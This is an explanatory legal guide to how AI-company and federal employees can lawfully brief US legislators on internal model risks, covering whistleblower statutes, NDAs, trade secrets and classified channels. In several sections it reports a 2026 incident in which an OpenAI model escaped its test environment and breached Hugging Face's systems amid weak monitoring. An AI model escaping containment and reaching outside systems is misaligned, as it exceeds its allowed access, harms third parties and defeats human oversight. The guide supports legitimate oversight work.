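# How AI Company Employees Can Lawfully Brief Legislators on Internal Model Risks

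## What a briefing to a legislator is and what the law must settle

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who can act on it. In the United States, some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now take such reports to Congress. They see things that outsiders do not, such as how a model behaved in safety tests or how well its safeguards hold. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, said in remarks his office released that AI whistleblowers had already come to him to say "that things aren't right".

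A briefing is any communication in which a worker tells a legislator or their staff about a risk seen inside the company. It can be a phone call or a day of sworn testimony. Federal and state statutes, employment contracts and trade secret law all affect what the worker may say and what the employer may do afterwards, and most of these rules predate the companies. What the worker may say and what the employer may do also depend on who receives the briefing.

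### Who can receive a briefing

Every member of Congress has a personal office, whose staff handle casework, or constituents' requests for help. The House and Senate also assign subjects, such as commerce or the judiciary, to committees of members, which have their own staff. A worker can approach either a personal office or a committee. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds is a nonpartisan office that advises the House on whistleblower cases. Its *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* suggests choosing by jurisdiction, by a member's stated interest in the topic or record with earlier whistleblowers, or by where the worker lives.

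The main difference between a committee and a member's personal office is the power to compel. Every standing committee can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. An individual member who does not chair a committee can only ask for voluntary cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). If a worker tells a personal office about an alarming test report and the company declines to share it, the office can write letters requesting it, but a committee with jurisdiction over the subject can order the company to produce it.

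A legislator's power to compel testimony also depends on party. Almost all House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, while most Senate committees require the consent of the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee. A sympathetic House member in the minority gets up to five minutes to question each witness at a hearing but cannot force anyone to appear.

Neither kind of office owes the worker a meeting. The Signals Network's *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022) warns tech workers that offices often vet a source's motives before agreeing to help, because companies may claim that a disclosure contains trade secrets and draw the legislator into litigation.

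State and city legislators are a third audience, which the law treats separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected State Statutes on Whistleblower Protections* notes that some state statutes protect people who give information to a member or committee of the state legislature. Michigan's Whistleblowers' Protection Act, in the *2021 Michigan Compiled Laws* (2021), is unusually explicit in defining "public body" to include members and employees of the state's legislative branch and the governing bodies of counties, cities and townships. A worker cannot assume that a law listing state legislators also covers a call to a US senator, or that a law listing members of Congress also covers a call to a state legislator.

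### From a phone call to a subpoena

Most of what congressional investigators learn reaches them informally. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) calls staff-level contacts and voluntary briefings "the unseen but predominant components of congressional investigations". In a voluntary briefing the worker takes no oath, usually talks to staff in private, and can stop at any point. But a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to wilfully give false information in an investigation or review under the authority of a committee or office of Congress. The Congressional Research Service reads the statute as covering interviews with committee staff. An honest mistake is not an offence under the statute, because it requires wilfulness.

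Invited testimony is also voluntary, but it leaves the witness far more exposed. Hearings are usually public, so the employer can watch. Witnesses often testify under oath, and a wilful lie on a material point is then perjury if enough members are present, normally two for a House committee and one for a Senate committee. A witness has no right to call evidence or cross-examine anyone. In the House, the witness's lawyer may advise only on constitutional rights. A House committee must close the session if a majority decides that the testimony may "defame, degrade, or incriminate" someone, which offers some reassurance to a witness who plans to name colleagues.

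A deposition falls between a private conversation and a public hearing. It is a recorded interview under oath that committee lawyers can conduct without any member present. For the Congress that began in 2025, the House let every standing committee except the Committee on Rules take depositions.

The recipient of a subpoena must comply unless a valid privilege applies, such as the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Wilful refusal is a misdemeanour that can bring up to a year in prison. The recipient generally cannot ask a court to cancel the subpoena in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, a recipient who objects usually refuses to comply, risks prosecution or a civil suit, and raises the objections in that proceeding.

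Some workers may still prefer to be compelled to testify, because a company will find it harder to accuse them of choosing to break a promise if the law required them to answer. Only a committee can compel testimony, which is another reason the choice of office matters. However, a subpoena does not by itself stop the employer from dismissing the witness later.

### Three separate legal questions

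Behind every briefing, whatever its form, stand three questions that different bodies of law answer.

1. May the employer punish the speaker? Employment law and whistleblower statutes decide this. Punishment of this kind goes by the name of retaliation, and it includes demotion and threats as well as dismissal.
2. May the employer sue for breach of contract? This turns on what the worker signed, above all any nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a worker to reveal what the employer treats as confidential.
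3. May the employer, or the state, act over secrets? A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner may have a claim even where no contract exists, and prosecutors may take an interest in copied documents or classified material.

Suppose an engineer tells committee staff that her company released a model after it failed a safety test, and she emails them the full test report, which also describes how the company trained the model. Suppose also that a whistleblower statute bars the company from firing her for this disclosure. That settles only the first question. Federal protections generally cover only the employment relationship, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* explains, and employers can also file civil suits or refer employees for criminal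 investigation. Her company may still try to sue her under her NDA. If the statute overrides NDAs for reports to Congress, the company may still allege that she disclosed a trade secret or stole a document.

If instead the employee's NDA has an exception for Congress and she describes the danger without revealing any secret, the company has no good claim against her for breach of contract or disclosure of secrets. But if no whistleblower statute covers her, the company may well be free to dismiss her for the briefing.

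The people she briefs have much stronger legal protection. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* advises House staff that nothing restricts Congress's ability to receive, possess and use trade secrets, although restrictions may bind the person who supplies them. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause also protects legislators' communications during legislative work, which includes investigations. So a staff member can lawfully read a document that the engineer had no right to send. The same guidance says that federal agencies and contractors must tell their workers that the right to report to Congress overrides any NDA, and that most modern private-sector whistleblower laws contain a similar provision. It adds that these rights "are not universal".

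### Why the speaker needs a statute

The engineer in the second version is exposed because American employment is "at will" by default, meaning that either side may end it at any time. As Muhl (2001) writes in *The employment-at-will doctrine*, a review in a federal labour journal, an employer can generally fire workers who have no written contract "for good cause, bad cause, or no cause at all". California, where several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, has put the rule in statute. Under *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), either party may end a job of no specified term by giving notice to the other.

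Courts have softened the at-will rule. Most states recognise an exception for dismissals that violate public policy, and some courts also enforce implied contracts or a duty of good faith. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) cautions in an overview that the at-will presumption remains strong, that workers find it difficult to show that an exception applies to them, and that some jurisdictions do not recognise every exception. Workers need an explicit statute if they want to know before the briefing, rather than after a lawsuit, whether dismissal would be unlawful.

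There are many such statutes because Congress has usually written them one industry at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*, an older overview, dates the first protections for federal employees to 1978 and counts at least 18 later laws for particular private industries. Congress has often acted after a scandal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces this pattern in finance, where the collapse of the energy trader Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects staff of listed companies who report specified kinds of fraud, and the 2008 crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Industries that have not yet had such a scandal, including technology, tend to have no law of their own. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that technology workers have no dedicated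 federal statute and must see whether a general law on workplace safety or securities fraud covers their case.

Whistleblower protections are uneven across federal agencies. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces the whistleblower provisions of more than 20 statutes, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Federal Trade Commission invites the public to report fraud and scams but has no statutory authority to protect people who do so from retaliation. An employee therefore cannot infer legal protection from an official invitation to report or a friendly reception in a congressional office.

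### Four tests that every law applies

A disclosure is protected if a law forbids the employer to punish the speaker for making it. The statutes vary, but they share a structure in which a disclosure must pass four tests to qualify.

- The speaker must be someone the law covers. The Whistleblower Protection Act, the main law for civilian federal employees, covers most career civil servants but leaves out political appointees and people in significant policy-making posts. Some other laws reach job applicants, interns and volunteers.
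- The subject must be on the law's list. For one statute that may mean fraud against shareholders, for another fraud in a federal contract. A few laws go further and include a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, the statutory phrase for a serious, concrete risk that a worker may report even if nobody has broken a law.
- The recipient must be one that the law recognises. Some laws protect reports only to named audiences, such as Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), while others also protect statements to the public.
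- The procedure must be right, both when speaking and afterwards. Classified information has to travel through lawful channels. A worker who suffers retaliation has 30 days to file a complaint under the Occupational Safety and Health Act and up to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act, by the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' account.

Failing one test is enough to lose the protection. Sayidali and her co-authors consider a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about dangers, but it would not protect this employee because it applies only to government staff. Some private-sector laws might cover the employee, but they generally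 require a specific kind of wrongdoing, and a foreseeable accident may involve none. Sayidali and her co-authors conclude only that protection would be "unclear". That seems right, because a lawyer might find a securities or contracting rule that the company had broken, though an employee deciding whether to speak can hardly count on it.

### How the issue reached AI

Workers at the AI companies made this complaint publicly on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing OpenAI's exit terms. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua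 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies hold important information about the risks of their systems, have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and cannot all be relied on to volunteer it. Insiders are therefore one of the few checks on these companies. But the signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies themselves. They also wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

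The second claim is accurate for most private-sector law. The first needs qualification when the listener is a public official. GAO found that several federal agencies have warned companies that overly broad NDAs are unenforceable if they restrict reports of wrongdoing to the government, so an agreement may forbid more than a court would uphold. A worker without a lawyer is unlikely to know this and may stay quiet because of the agreement.

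The letter asked the companies for four commitments:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, nor take away vested economic benefits because of such criticism.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, including in public, so long as it protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
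4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The four commitments do not mention legislators. The signatories had regulators, boards and the public in mind, and they asked employers to adopt the commitments voluntarily. A company can deal with the confidentiality complaint by rewriting its contracts. It can also promise not to retaliate, but a worker would still have to prove that it broke the promise. The fear of retaliation has outlasted the letter. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, though the company denies any connection. Only legislation can protect workers across the industry who report dangers that break no law, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, is an attempt to do so.

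## Classifying the concern as a broken law, a public danger or a policy view

A worker preparing to brief a legislator can choose how to describe what she saw. The same facts may support a report of a broken law, a warning about a danger or a complaint about priorities, and the law treats these very differently.

- A legal violation is conduct that breaks a statute, rule or regulation. The speaker needs a rule to point to, and facts suggesting that the company has broken it or is about to.
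- A public danger is a serious, concrete risk to people's health or safety, whether or not any rule forbids it. The speaker needs facts about the harm, including its cause, how likely it is and how soon it could come.
- A policy view is disagreement with a lawful decision. It needs no evidence beyond the speaker's own judgement, and whistleblower statutes generally do not protect it.

*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that in November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic worried that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting the technology race first. Stated in such general terms, the worry is a policy view, even if it is well founded. It might become a report of a public danger if a staff member added a specific test result and a release date.

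Most of the case law on these distinctions comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA), which covers only federal civil servants. That case law still matters to company staff because the law for employees of federal contractors and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act both repeat the WPA's phrase "substantial and specific danger." Courts applying those laws would probably look to the WPA rulings, though the rulings concern park police and missile workers rather than AI researchers.

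### How much proof a legal violation needs

An employee reporting a violation need not show that anyone actually broke the law or rule out every innocent explanation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). A violation that has not happened yet also qualifies if it is "real and immediate". The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, reasoned that employees would otherwise have to speak without protection or wait for the violation and risk being blamed for it.

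Reports of trivial breaches are not protected. In one case, an employee complained about how the tax authority handled the pink envelopes used for mail meant only for the addressee, and the court held that this was not a protected disclosure. An AI worker who reports that a colleague filed a safety form two days late would probably not be protected either.

The WPA covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation". A company employee may identify a real violation that her statute does not cover, for instance because the statute covers only securities fraud.

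### The "substantial and specific danger" doctrine

Congress first protected federal employees who reported dangers when it passed the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. In examples that courts still quote, the Senate committee behind the Act said it would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was not doing enough for the environment.

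The leading case concerns a police budget. In late 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter that her force had too few officers to keep its parks and roads safe. She said much the same to a House appropriations staffer, who informed Chambers's supervisor. The Interior Department put Chambers on leave within days of the article and removed her in July 2004. The Board upheld the removal, calling the matter "a classic policy disagreement".

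The appeals court sent the case back in the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008). The Board had used the test for gross mismanagement, a separate category in the WPA, under which criticism of a lawful policy earned protection only if reasonable people could not debate that the policy was wrong. The court held that a danger to the public needs its own test, even when the danger results from a policy decision. It named three main factors:

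1. How likely is the harm? A danger that could cause harm only "under speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.
2. When might the harm occur? Harm in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
3. What is the nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences?

Likelihood and timing determine whether the danger is specific, and the consequences determine whether it is substantial. A disclosure must satisfy both words.

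The Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) applied these factors to what Chambers had told the reporter. She said that accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where often only two officers were on duty instead of the recommended four. The court held that the WPA protected this statement because it described a serious harm, gave a cause and concerned something that had already happened. Chambers had also said that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, and she argued that this figure was part of her overall message about safety. The court refused to protect that remark, reasoning in effect that a budget figure does not describe a danger.

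In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board cancelled both Chambers's leave and her removal because the department had not shown that it would have acted without her protected disclosure. The decision came seven years after the department put her on leave.

Other rulings help show which concerns count as a public danger. The Federal Circuit cited two cases in which the Board protected the employee. A designer of body armour warned that soldiers faced mines far more powerful than those he had been told to design for, and a worker reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood and was exposing others. In another case, an employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons objected to a plan to give safety management to people without the right training. Her allegations were detailed enough for the case to proceed, but that was not a final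 ruling in her favour. The "public" can also be quite a small group, as when the Board accepted a complaint about workers who handled toxic residue from missiles.

The court held in 1999 that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" did not qualify, and the Board has rejected perils that are remote or that involve no particular person, place or thing. The armour and nuclear cases show that a worker can still warn about harm that has not happened yet, but both workers could explain how the harm would come about.

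A researcher who believes that an AI model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe may think nothing is more important to report. Under the *Chambers* factors, though, the size of the catastrophe makes the danger substantial but doesn't make it specific, and a court could well call a 1% chance improbable.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal standard suits the uncertainty of AI risks better than California's law, whose threshold for safety disclosures is more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They are right that the federal standard does not require a catastrophe, since an increase in traffic accidents was enough for Chambers. But it protects disclosures least when the harm is distant and experts dispute its probability, as is true of many of the risks that most worry AI researchers.

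### Reasonable belief

An employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected if her belief was reasonable. A court applies an objective test, asking whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out could reasonably have reached the same conclusion.

In *Chambers*, the court found her belief reasonable because she had expertise in public safety, she knew the areas her force patrolled, and her supervisor had accepted that patrol staffing could affect traffic safety. It did not require her to prove that the missing officers had caused the accidents.

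An AI engineer who runs a company's safety tests would be in a similar position if she reported that a safeguard fails. A colleague in sales who heard about the failure over lunch would have a weaker case. Even the engineer could lose if the company had fixed the problem and she had ignored an email about the fix, because the legal test includes facts she could easily have checked.

An employee's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere. Since 2012, the WPA has specified that a disclosure does not lose protection because of the employee's motive or because someone had already disclosed the information. The WPA excludes communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that the information shows a violation or a substantial and specific danger. A worker may therefore oppose her employer's policy and still make a protected disclosure about the policy's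 effects.

### One warning, stated three ways

A warning from inside OpenAI shows how much the classification can matter. Months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. *The New York Times* viewed the messages, and its account appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

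OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for concerns, according to a Chinese-language summary, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). OpenAI's own review gives the employees some support. The company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

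On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led 28 members of Congress in demanding details of the breach (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). In October, Casar and other House Democrats complained that OpenAI's reply dated 31 August had not mentioned the employees' warnings (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026).

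The two employees wrote to executives. Suppose that one of them had instead briefed committee staff before the breach.

She could have reported a legal violation, saying either that a specific law required the monitoring or that the company had told a regulator it monitored these tests when it did not. More whistleblower statutes would cover this version than any other, and she would not have to show that anyone was likely to get hurt. But she would have difficulty finding a law that applied, because the emails were about poor monitoring, which is not unlawful in itself, and Constantin notes that even Europe's AI rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames. If she named a law that plainly did not apply, a court might find her belief unreasonable.

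To present the concern as a public danger, she would describe which models were in testing, what outside systems they could reach, who was watching them and when the next test would start. She would not need to cite a rule, but timing would matter a great deal. If she spoke after the late-May escapes and knew about them, she could point to something that had already happened, as Chambers did with the accidents. Before then, she would have had only a prediction, which the company could have called speculative. OpenAI has since said that its new monitors, in a replay, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That suggests the employees were right about monitoring, but whether her belief was reasonable depends on what she could have known when she spoke.

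This version has three drawbacks. First, few current laws protect company staff who report a danger that breaks no rule. Second, the details that make a danger specific are the ones a company is most likely to treat as confidential. Third, it is unclear whether an attack on another company's computers endangers "public health or safety" at all. The protected disclosures in *Chambers* and the cases it cited all concerned physical danger to people. Her case would be stronger if the facts showed that the models might reach a hospital or a power grid. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ease this third problem because it would also cover dangers to national security.

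As a policy view, the warning would be that OpenAI puts release dates ahead of careful testing and should slow down. She could say this without revealing confidential details or asking a lawyer which statute applied, and a legislator drafting an AI bill might find this version the most useful. But it resembles the Senate committee's example of the environmental employee, so even a law as broad as the WPA would not stop her employer from punishing her for it.

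She may combine the versions, and often should. Adding a policy opinion does not remove the protection for a factual warning. But that protection does not cover everything said alongside the warning, as Chambers found with her budget figure, so the dated facts should be sufficient on their own.

### Where common model risks fit

Misleading safety statements are the easiest concerns to classify as legal violations. The worker needs the statement, its date and audience, and an internal record that contradicts it. The audience matters because different laws cover what a company tells investors, customers and government agencies. A misleading claim in a blog post may not violate any law that protects workers who report violations of it.

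Departures from a published safety framework are harder to classify. A framework sets out the tests and safeguards a developer will apply to its models. Skipping a promised test is a legal violation if a statute makes the framework binding, and it may be one if the company keeps telling investors or regulators that it follows the framework. Otherwise the company has broken a promise, and the worker's concern is close to a policy dispute unless she can show what danger the skipped test left in place. She should note which version of the framework applied at the time, because companies revise their frameworks.

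Weak security for model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model, is usually best classified as a public danger. Harm would require someone to steal the weights and then misuse the model, and an employer will argue that both are speculative. Independent researchers told the *Times* that they had found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have exposed the company's code. An employee who could show a similar route to the weights, and explain what the stolen model could do, would have a much stronger case than one who said only that security was poor. If the company's security fell short of a standard set by contract or regulation, she might also be able to report a legal violation.

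A worker whose worrying test results break no rule has to rely entirely on the public danger category. If a test finds that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, the concern is more specific when the worker can add that the safeguards failed to block the answers and that release is two weeks away. A chart showing that each model is better at biology than the last is much weaker evidence. An employer may reply that the model is still in testing and has no users to harm, but this is less convincing since the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test environment.

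## Federal employees who take AI concerns to Congress

A small centre in the Commerce Department tests how safely new frontier models perform. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its scientists are civil servants, so the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA) can protect them, while it does not protect employees of OpenAI or Anthropic.

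ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from the news site The Information, which said that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, who in the AP's case were two former government officials. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions.

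The centre also has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Critics told the AP they feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the tech industry. Others argued that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

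Suppose a scientist at the centre finds that a company's model gives useful help with making a pathogen. Her managers shelve her report, and the company plans to release the model in three weeks. She wants to tell the staff of a Senate committee.

### The Lloyd-La Follette Act

Congress gave federal employees a right to speak to legislators long before it gave them much protection against retaliation. The Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912, still in force as 5 U.S.C. § 7211, provides that their right to petition Congress, or to furnish information to either House, a committee or a member, "may not be interfered with or denied". The Act does not list approved subjects, so an employee may give Congress her opinion of AI policy as well as a warning about one model. She may also go to any member, including one in the minority party.

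The Act's weakness is that it provides no complaints procedure and no remedy of its own, such as reinstatement or back pay. If a manager dismissed the scientist for her briefing, she could say that he had interfered with her right, but she would need another statute to get her job back.

Congress has tried to enforce the right through its control of spending. Annual appropriations acts forbid the government to pay the salary of any official who prevents, or threatens to prevent, another employee from communicating with Congress. Grassley (2026) describes one case in a letter to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. In 2016 GAO decided that housing department officials had broken this rule by stopping a regional director from speaking to Congress, and in 2017 the department began to recover part of their pay. The rule might well deter officials,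 but it doesn't directly help the employee.

The executive branch has never fully accepted that its staff may go to Congress on their own. In 2003 Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency, threatened to fire its chief actuary, Richard Foster, if Foster sent Congress his cost estimates for a drug bill. The Justice Department concluded in a 2004 opinion that agency officials had the authority to control such disclosures, while GAO concluded that the government should not have paid Scully's salary. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have at times been reluctant to settle the dispute. Like the scientist, Foster was a technical expert whose superiors wanted to keep his numbers from Congress.

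### What the Whistleblower Protection Act adds

The WPA supplies the missing remedy, but for a narrower range of subjects. It forbids managers to take, withhold or threaten a personnel action because of a protected disclosure. Personnel actions include transfers, reassignments and poor appraisals as well as dismissal. The scientist could report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, under the tests that courts developed in *Chambers*. The WPA also protects three kinds of disclosure that are mostly about how an agency behaves:

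- Gross mismanagement is an act or omission by managers that creates a substantial risk of significant harm to the agency's ability to accomplish its mission. Shelving an alarming result might qualify at a centre that exists to find such results.
- A gross waste of funds is spending that is "more than debatable" and far out of proportion to the benefit the government can expect.
- An abuse of authority is an arbitrary use of power that harms someone's rights or brings an advantage to the official or to people the official favours. Burying a test result to help a particular company would be a strong example, if the scientist had evidence of the motive.

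A 2012 amendment also covers the censorship of research, which it defines as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" research, analysis or technical information. This closely fits the scientist's case, but the amendment protects her only if she reasonably believes that the censorship causes, or will cause, one of the harms on the WPA's list. She would therefore have to connect an unexplained decision to stop publishing to one of those harms, such as a violation of law or the danger from the model.

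She should also explain the government's part in the problem. The Merit Systems Protection Board has held that a report of an outside organisation's wrongdoing counts under the WPA only if it implicates the government's interests and good name. If she said only that a company was careless, her agency could argue that the WPA did not apply. That argument would be much weaker if she said that a federal centre had found the danger and kept quiet about it.

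The WPA's rules also depend on who receives the disclosure. Its general clause protects disclosures to anyone, including reporters, unless a law "specifically" prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs. The clause on Congress, in section 2302 of title 5 of the US Code, has no exception for disclosures that a law prohibits. Protection under that clause depends only on the subject of the information and whether it is classified. The table below assumes that the WPA covers the employee and that she is reporting one of the listed subjects.

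| Information | To the press | To Congress | To the Special Counsel or an inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, and no statute specifically forbids disclosure | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Unclassified, but a statute specifically forbids disclosure | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Classified by the head of an agency outside the intelligence community | Not protected | Protected if it reveals no intelligence sources or methods | Protected |
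| Classified by an intelligence agency | Not protected | Not protected by this clause | Protected |

### Company secrets in government files

A scientist who tests company models will know things the companies regard as secret, and her agency will probably have rules against revealing them. The Supreme Court limited the effect of such rules in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, had told a reporter that the government was cancelling air marshals' overnight missions despite a hijacking threat. The government fired him for violating a regulation against revealing "sensitive security information".

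The Court ruled for MacLean on two grounds. First, "specifically prohibited by law" refers to statutes, not to an agency's rules and regulations. Second, the statute must itself forbid the disclosure and leave the agency no discretion, and the statute behind the air marshals' rule had left the details to the agency. An agency therefore cannot take away its employees' protection by writing a confidentiality policy. The same reasoning should apply to a testing agreement between the AI centre and a company, because an agreement is not a statute either.

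The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, is a harder problem because it is a statute. Under the Act, a federal employee commits a crime by disclosing trade secrets or other confidential business information learned at work "to any extent not authorized by law". A convicted employee loses the job and can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year.

If the scientist spoke to a reporter, her protection might depend on whether a court found this statute specific enough under *MacLean*. That question doesn't arise if she briefs Congress, because the WPA then bars retaliation even for information that a statute forbids her to disclose. But the WPA restricts only her managers and does not restrict prosecutors. Whether she has committed a crime depends on whether some law authorised the briefing.

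Federal employees have a good argument that the law allows them to take AI concerns to Congress. The Lloyd-La Follette Act gives them a right to furnish information to Congress, and the Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA) protects them when they do so about a subject it lists. The executive branch has also come close to conceding the point. In *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), a notice about a draft form for federal staff, the Office of Personnel Management defined confidential information to include "proprietary" material but accepted that employees may disclose such information in narrow circumstances, including disclosures to Congress that the WPA protects.

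However, neither statute mentions trade secrets, and a prosecutor could cite the Justice Department's 2004 opinion. The court decisions that favour disclosure to Congress mostly concern agencies rather than individuals. In *Ashland Oil v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), for instance, a federal appeals court let the commission give a House subcommittee data on gas reserves that Ashland considered trade secrets. The subcommittee had asked for the data, and the commission had decided to supply it. An employee who hands over a file on her own initiative can't rely on that case in the same way.

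The argument for authorisation looks stronger, but few people would want to be the first to test it in court. The scientist can avoid most of the risk by describing the danger, the shelved report and the release date without explaining how the company built its model. The committee can then request the report from the Commerce Department, which would bring the situation much closer to *Ashland*.

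### Classified information and the intelligence route

The scientist's results might be classified, particularly if they concern weapons. The WPA would still protect a disclosure to Congress if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community, such as the Commerce Department, had classified the information and it revealed no intelligence sources or methods. If her tests drew on material classified by the National Security Agency (NSA), this protection would not cover that material. She could still take it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation, provided she handled it securely.

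Intelligence agency employees have a separate route because the WPA does not cover those agencies. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" first takes it to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible, and the agency head then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the concern credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency head through the inspector general, and must follow directions on how to contact the committees securely.

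An urgent concern is a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, but not a difference of opinion on public policy. An NSA analyst who found that her agency was using an unsafe model in a secret operation might well have an urgent concern. Her belief that a commercial model was too dangerous to release would be less likely to fit the definition.

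The 1998 law created a way to reach Congress but did not forbid retaliation. A presidential directive forbade it in October 2012, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-342*. The directive covered ordinary personnel actions and also security clearance decisions, which matter because an intelligence officer who loses her clearance usually cannot do her job. Congress later put similar protections into statute.

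### Who else the WPA leaves out

The WPA excludes the Federal Bureau of Investigation, whose staff have their own statute, and GAO. It does not cover the Postal Service, the courts, most legislative staff or uniformed members of the armed forces, though separate laws cover service members and some congressional staff. It also does not cover employees of government contractors, who have a different statute even when they run the same tests as federal employees.

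The WPA can also protect applicants and former employees. A disclosure can qualify even if the speaker made it before applying for a federal job. An engineer who left an AI company, briefed Congress and was then refused a post at the centre because of the briefing might therefore have a claim against the centre, even though the WPA gave her no claim against the company.

An informal reporting line to the White House should not by itself cost the centre's staff their WPA coverage. Coverage depends on an employee's position and agency, and a scientist on the Commerce Department's payroll still works in an executive department. Coverage is less certain for the three senior officials in the Reuters story. If they formally changed employer, it would depend on whether the new office counted as an "agency" under the WPA and whether their new jobs were policy-making posts, which the Act excludes.

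The First Amendment can protect some public employees whom the WPA does not cover. Courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. But the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment does not protect what employees say as part of their official duties. It would therefore not protect an employee's memo to a supervisor about a failed test, though it might protect a private conversation with a senator's office.

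### Agreements that agencies ask staff to sign

Federal agencies may not use a nondisclosure agreement to take away an employee's right to speak to Congress. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(13), they may not implement or enforce one unless it includes a prescribed statement that the agreement does not alter employees' existing rights relating to communications to Congress, reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, or other whistleblower protections.

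The "anti-gag" rule grew out of a dispute in 1987, when the Defense Department tried to make Ernie Fitzgerald, who had exposed fraud there, sign an agreement that would have stopped him from giving information to Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley responded by putting the rule in an appropriations act for 1988, and Congress made it permanent in 2012.

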